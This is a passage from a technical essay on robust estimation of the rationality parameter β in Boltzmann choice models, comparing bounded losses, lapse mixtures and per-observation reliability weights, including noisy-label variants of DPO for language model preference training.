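The designer sets q between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula approaches −ln p. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, known as the mean absolute error. The loss on any one choice is at most 1/q, so with q = 0.2 it cannot exceed 5.

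A second bounded loss replaces the ordinary logarithm with the *t-logarithm*, (p^(1−t) − 1)/(1 − t). Ding and Vishwanathan applied it to logistic regression in 2010. The negative t-logarithm is generalized cross entropy with q = 1 − t, so t = 0.8 and q = 0.2 define the same loss.

The estimate of β depends on the slope of the loss. Differentiating generalized cross entropy gives the slope of −ln p multiplied by p^q, so each choice counts in proportion to p^q. An error with cost gap C has a probability of about exp(−Cβ) once Cβ is well above 1. Its pull on β therefore changes from about C to about

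C × exp(−qCβ)

At β = 3.89 and q = 0.2, the pull of the costly error drops from 20 to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. A routine error keeps 46 percent of its pull, and a correct routine choice keeps nearly all of it. The pull is strongest for errors with a gap of about 1/(qβ), which is 1.3 here, and weakens as the gap grows beyond that. Statisticians call a loss with this property *redescending*.

The protection works only if β is not already small. At β = 0.1, the model gives the costly error a probability of 12 percent, so p^q is still large and the error's pull is 11.5.

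### The running example with q = 0.2

The next table repeats the earlier experiment, in which one error of varying size joins the 100 routine choices.

| Gap of the additional error | β, maximum likelihood | β, q = 0.2 | β, q = 0.2, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| no such error | 3.89 | 4.86 | 3.89 |
| 1 | 3.49 | 4.36 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 3.18 | 4.43 | 3.54 |
| 5 | 2.59 | 4.80 | 3.84 |
| 20 | 1.27 | 4.86 | 3.89 |

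The costly error no longer affects the estimate, but the unscaled estimate is too high even without that error, because the loss discounts routine errors as well as extreme ones. At β = 4.86, the model predicts that she gets 0.8 percent of routine choices wrong, but she actually got 2 percent wrong.

*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the probabilities that minimize this loss are proportional to the true ones raised to the power 1/(1 − q). For someone who follows the Boltzmann model, this inflates the estimate of β by a factor of 1/(1 − q), or 1.25 at q = 0.2. Multiplying the estimate by 1 − q corrects the distortion, as in the last column.

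The choice of q matters more than the choice of lapse rate did. A lapse rate of one in a million was enough to protect β from the costly error, but with q = 0.01 the rescaled estimate is only 1.6, because the error still has much of its effect. The estimate is 3.66 at q = 0.05 and 3.89 at about q = 0.1 and above.

A large q causes a different problem. At q = 1, a correct choice and an error at the same gap pull β equally hard in opposite directions, so β rises without limit for anyone who gets more than half of her routine choices right. We can still infer from the fit which option she prefers, but not how reliably she chooses it.

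### Why the starting point matters

The log-likelihood of β has a single peak, so any sensible search finds it, but a bounded loss can have two local minima. One is at a high β, where the fit ignores the extreme error, and the other is near zero, where the fit accounts for the error.

With q = 0.2, a second solution appears in the running example only if the costly error has a gap above about 71. If the gap is 80, maximum likelihood gives β = 0.005. A learner that starts its search from that estimate, a natural choice, settles at 0.007, while one that starts above about 0.04 reaches 4.86. The total loss is 65 at the low solution and 12 at the high one, so a learner that tries several starting points and compares the losses will pick the right solution.

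Bondugula and colleagues report that generalized cross entropy is not *convex* when combined with the Boltzmann formula, so its curve can have more than one valley, and that it tends to underfit complex data. They restore convexity by replacing the Boltzmann formula with another rule for turning values into probabilities, and report good accuracy on image benchmarks containing wrong labels.

A convex loss, however, doesn't protect the estimate of β from one very costly error. Its slope can only stay the same or get steeper as a choice looks worse, so the error's pull on β grows at least in proportion to its gap, as it does under maximum likelihood. A loss that ignores extreme errors can't be convex, so using one risks introducing a second solution.

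### Simulated people with known parameters

In *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025) tested these losses on models that psychologists fit to human choices. They simulated people with known parameters, replaced some of the simulated choices with coin flips, and checked how well each method recovered the parameters.

One of the two tasks tests learning. A person sees four cues 45 times each and learns by trial and error whether to respond to each one. A correct response leads to the better outcome 80 percent of the time. The model for this task has a learning rate, two biases and an inverse temperature, β. In the other task, the person makes 60 choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The model for that task has a discount rate, a sensitivity to time and a β.

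For each task, they drew 200 simulated people, generated each person's choices 100 times, and replaced 0, 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent of the choices. This gave 20,000 fits per method at each replacement level. The score was the correlation between true and fitted parameters across the 200 people.

The inverse temperature suffered most. The table gives its correlations, with the t-logarithm at t = 0.8 as the bounded loss.

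| Task | Random choices | Maximum likelihood | Lapse mixture | Bounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Learning | 5% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Learning | 10% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Learning | 25% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Payments | 0% | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Payments | 5% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Payments | 10% | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Payments | 25% | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

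Random choices affected the discount rate estimates much less. Under maximum likelihood, their correlation fell from 0.70 without random choices to 0.57 when a quarter of the choices were random. The problem therefore matters mainly to economists who want to know how consistent people are, not just how patient they are.

Guo and colleagues conclude that generalized cross entropy with q = 0.2 recovers the parameters best at 5 percent, and they report a correlation of 0.77 for the inverse temperature in the learning task. That figure is doubtful because the t-logarithm at t = 0.8 is the same function but scored 0.60. All four correlations for generalized cross entropy at 5 percent also match those at 0 percent to three decimals, so someone probably copied the wrong row. Even with the lower figure, a bounded loss still beats both alternatives at 5 percent. In the payment task, the two versions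 of the loss give consistent results.

The mixture does worst where it can't separate lapses from noisy choices. In the payment task, it estimated a lapse rate of 7.7 percent when there were no lapses and 11.8 percent when the true rate was 5 percent. Guo and colleagues attribute its weak recovery of β to this trade-off between lapses and noise, which also made β infinite in the running example's joint fit. In the learning task, the mixture estimated the lapse rate accurately and outperformed the bounded loss when random choices were common.

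Mean absolute error failed almost completely. Its correlation for the inverse temperature was about zero in both tasks, even without random choices. This is expected, because the loss pushes β towards infinity for anyone who is usually right. But that doesn't explain why it also failed on the other two parameters in the payment task. Guo and colleagues mention that this loss needs many more observations and search steps than the others.

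### Statistical power, and a comparison with dynamic noise

Researchers often fit these models to test whether two groups, such as patients and healthy people, differ. Guo and colleagues therefore simulated two groups with different average learning rates and counted how often a test detected the difference at p < 0.001. When 5 percent of choices were random, the detection rate for a medium-sized difference fell from 0.93 to 0.09 under maximum likelihood and from 0.90 to 0.48 under the lapse mixture.

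These results do not show whether the mixture or a bounded loss is better. With random choices present, the t-logarithm at t = 0.8 detected the difference 59 percent of the time and generalized cross entropy at q = 0.2 detected it 29 percent of the time, although the two are the same loss at these settings. The collapse under maximum likelihood is also surprisingly steep, given that the correlation for the learning rate fell only from 0.69 to 0.49.

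They also tried dynamic noise estimation, the method that tracks spells of random choice, on the payment task with 5 percent random choices. Its correlation for the inverse temperature was 0.34, slightly below that of maximum likelihood. The simulation scattered the random choices independently, so there were no spells to detect and the method's two extra parameters were of little use. On real data from the same task, it fitted slightly better than maximum likelihood, but not by enough to justify those parameters (its median Akaike score was 55.5, against 49.1 for maximum likelihood, where lower is better). Guo and colleagues argue that spells matter mostly in learning tasks, where a person whose attention lapses loses track of which option pays.

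None of these tests contains a single extreme error. The coin flips replace easy and hard choices alike, and half the time they match the option the model predicted. The closest case is an illustration with one simulated learner, in which 10 of the choices were forced to go against a confident prediction. The peak of the likelihood moved far from the true parameters, but the illustration doesn't include the other losses.

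The models also had only three or four parameters to recover, whereas IRL may have to learn a reward for every kind of road. And a correlation can't detect an error that affects everyone equally. If a method halved every person's β, the correlation would still be perfect, so the test would miss both a uniform flattening and the 25 percent inflation at q = 0.2.

### Discounting extreme situations whatever the person chose

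A bounded loss gives less weight to choices that are improbable under the model. The weighted estimator of Croux and colleagues instead gives less weight to unusual situations, regardless of what the person did in them.

The method takes the centre and spread of the three quarters of the observations whose explanatory variables cluster most tightly. It then measures each observation's distance from that centre, in units of the spread. An observation gets a weight of zero if it lies farther out than 97.5 percent of normally distributed data would, and an ordinary logistic regression on the rest gives the slopes. Croux and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal, and recommend it mainly because existing software can run it in a few lines of code.

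In their simulation with bad leverage points, where the maximum likelihood slopes collapsed, the weighted slope estimates averaged 0.136 and 0.135, close to the true value of 0.1414. The weighted model classified 63.5 percent of the original observations correctly, compared with 59.4 percent for maximum likelihood. But on clean data, the mean squared error of the slopes nearly doubled, from about 0.005 to 0.010, because the estimator also discards sound observations that lie far from the rest.

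In the running example, as long as the routine gaps stay close to 1, the estimator discards the choice at gap 20 and returns β = 3.89. It would also discard correct choices at that gap, but these hardly affect β. Because it fixes the weights before fitting β, the remaining log-likelihood has a single peak.

The method stops working when high stakes are common. If she makes 100 routine choices and 100 choices with a gap of 20, one of them wrong, the tightest three quarters must include both kinds. The method then treats a gap of 20 as ordinary, so the error keeps its full weight and the estimate falls back to 1.27.

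Discarding unusual situations also works better when the reward is known than when it must be learned. If the learner has to infer how much the driver minds danger, the icy mornings are both the unusual situations and its only evidence about danger. Discarding them protects the estimate of β but leaves the learner with only its prior about danger, even if the driver refused the road every time.

### Wrong labels in language model training

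Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. Annotators compare two answers to a prompt, and some of their labels are wrong. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model on these comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward as the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model and its probability under a frozen reference copy. The Boltzmann formula converts the difference between the two answers' rewards, called the *margin*, into the probability of the label. The margin corresponds to β times the cost gap, so a wrong label on a pair with a large margin is a costly error.

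Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that neither DPO nor four of its variants is redescending, though several of the variants were meant to withstand noise. One smooths the labels, treating each as, say, 99 percent right and 1 percent wrong. Smoothing differs from a lapse mixture because it averages two log-probabilities, one of which still falls without limit, while a mixture averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. In the running example, 1 percent smoothing gives β = 1.22, even lower than the 1.27 from plain maximum likelihood.

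Hölder-DPO multiplies the pull of each label by p^γ, the same form as the p^q of generalized cross entropy. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 10 to 40 percent of the labels flipped. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every level. They also trained larger models on a multilingual dialogue data set with 40 percent of labels flipped. GPT-4 preferred Ministral-8B's answers to the data set's own 63 percent of the time under Hölder-DPO, compared with 58 percent under DPO. For the 12-billion-parameter NeMo, the rates were 65 and 60 percent.

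The method also estimates what share of the labels is wrong. In the film review task, its estimates were accurate when the true share was up to about 20 percent and too low beyond that. With γ = 2, the setting used in the main experiments, it estimated 24 percent when the true share was 40 percent. With γ = 6, it estimated 41 percent, but a smaller fraction of the labels it flagged were wrong. A designer who doesn't know the true share can't tell which γ to use.

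Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25 percent of the labels were wrong in Anthropic's widely used data set of helpful and harmless dialogue. Removing the labels it flagged improved every method Fujisawa and colleagues tested, and plain DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original. However, when they read the flagged examples, they found many in which both answers complied with a harmful request. An annotator choosing between two bad answers may not be making a mistake, and deleting such pairs removes the cases where annotators' priorities are hardest to infer.

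### Recovering the ranking without the size of the reward

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses losses for which the loss on a label and the loss on its opposite always add up to the same constant. Mean absolute error is one example, since (1 − p) + p = 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to the label. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, the expected loss equals the loss on clean labels times 1 − 2ε, plus a constant. The reward that best fits the clean labels therefore also best fits the noisy ones, as long as fewer than half are wrong.

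This guarantees only the order of the options. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward with the right order is enough for the trained model to improve on the reference model, but we can't use the order alone to measure rationality or decide whether a three-minute detour is worth it. In the running example, a symmetric loss sends β to infinity.

Hölder-DPO has the same limit at γ = 2. In Fujisawa and colleagues' version of the objective, each label then contributes 3p² − 2p³. The values for p and 1 − p always sum to 1, so the loss is symmetric. If annotators label a pair one way 98 percent of the time, the objective does not limit how large the margin grows. Training for only a few passes through the data keeps the margin finite.

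### A reliability weight for every comparison

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, bring separate confidence to language models instead of a bounded loss. Each comparison gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and the label's probability becomes

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

The learner uses the label as given when the weight w is 1, ignores it when w is ½, and reverses it when w is 0. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the annotator's label. The penalty levels off, so it stays finite even for a full reversal. The method first fits plain DPO, then alternates between updating the weights and retraining the model.

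Luo and colleagues also show that if the learner knows the true margin m and a single label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible guess about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(m)). This is the Boltzmann error formula, so costly errors are the easiest to detect, and no method can reliably detect an error when m is near zero.

In one of their simulations, which is close to the running example, they flipped 5 or 10 percent of the labels, but only on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5. The weights flagged 95 percent of the flipped labels and 0.8 percent of the correct ones. The error in the direction of the reward was 0.150 for plain DPO and 0.092 with the weights, compared with 0.078 for a fit to the correct labels. A likelihood that allows for a constant flip rate, a close relative of the lapse mixture, gave an error of 0.093, and dropping the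 labels that fit worst gave 0.095. For isolated, clear-cut errors, all three remedies therefore improved on plain DPO considerably and by similar amounts.

That measure leaves out the scale of the reward, which a costly error distorts most. Luo and colleagues note that only choices between nearly equal options identify the scale, and their guarantees cover only the reward's direction. The guarantees also require the first fit to have roughly the right direction. Random flips in the choices usually preserve that direction, but flips that depend on some feature of the answers can change it, as a shared false belief would.

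With a real language model, the weights were less precise. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons, with up to 30 percent of the labels flipped at random. They measured its win rate, which is how often a judge model preferred its answers to those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. Plain DPO's win rate fell from 46 percent with 10 percent of labels flipped to 34.5 percent with 30 percent flipped. The weighted method stayed between 53 and 55 percent, level with the strongest earlier method they tested. Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO, even when given the true flip rate.

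Yet the weights identified only about 30 percent of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged 11 to 13 percent of the unflipped ones. The weighted method also won 53 percent of comparisons when no labels were flipped, so some of its advantage must come from something other than undoing the flips, perhaps correcting for errors already in the data. Luo and colleagues did not test Hölder-DPO, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods.

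### How the remedies compare on an unknown reward

When the gaps are known, all three remedies can keep the costly error from lowering β. They help less when the learner has to infer the reward. In the earlier example, the driver chose the icy road on one of 20 mornings. With β fixed at 3.89, maximum likelihood puts the danger at 10.8 minutes, when the true figure is 30. A lapse mixture with ε = 0.02 also gives 10.8, and generalized cross entropy with q = 0.2 gives 10.9.

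Under maximum likelihood, the true danger of 30 minutes fits 74 nats worse than the best estimate, a gap no reasonable prior could outweigh. The corresponding gap is only 0.8 nats under the lapse mixture and 1.9 units under the bounded loss, so with either remedy even a fairly loose prior centred on 30 minutes would keep the inferred danger near the truth. Without such a prior, the estimates from both remedies still imply that she hardly minds the ice.

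Their other differences come from what each treats as an error:

| Remedy | What it assumes | What the designer must set | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse mixture | Some choices are random, independently of each other and of the stakes | The lapse rate ε, or a prior for it | Errors recur because of a false belief or a spell of inattention, or too few choices have large gaps to separate ε from β |
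| Separate confidence for each observation | Most choices are reliable, and a few are much less so | A prior over β, especially near zero, and how quickly old evidence fades if β changes over time | The first reward estimate is badly wrong, so good choices look unreliable, or the reward leaves out something the person cares about |
| Bounded loss | Choices that the model finds almost impossible say little about β or the reward | The bound q, and a correction for the inflated β | q is too small for the gap, the search starts near β = 0, or a large share of the choices is wrong |
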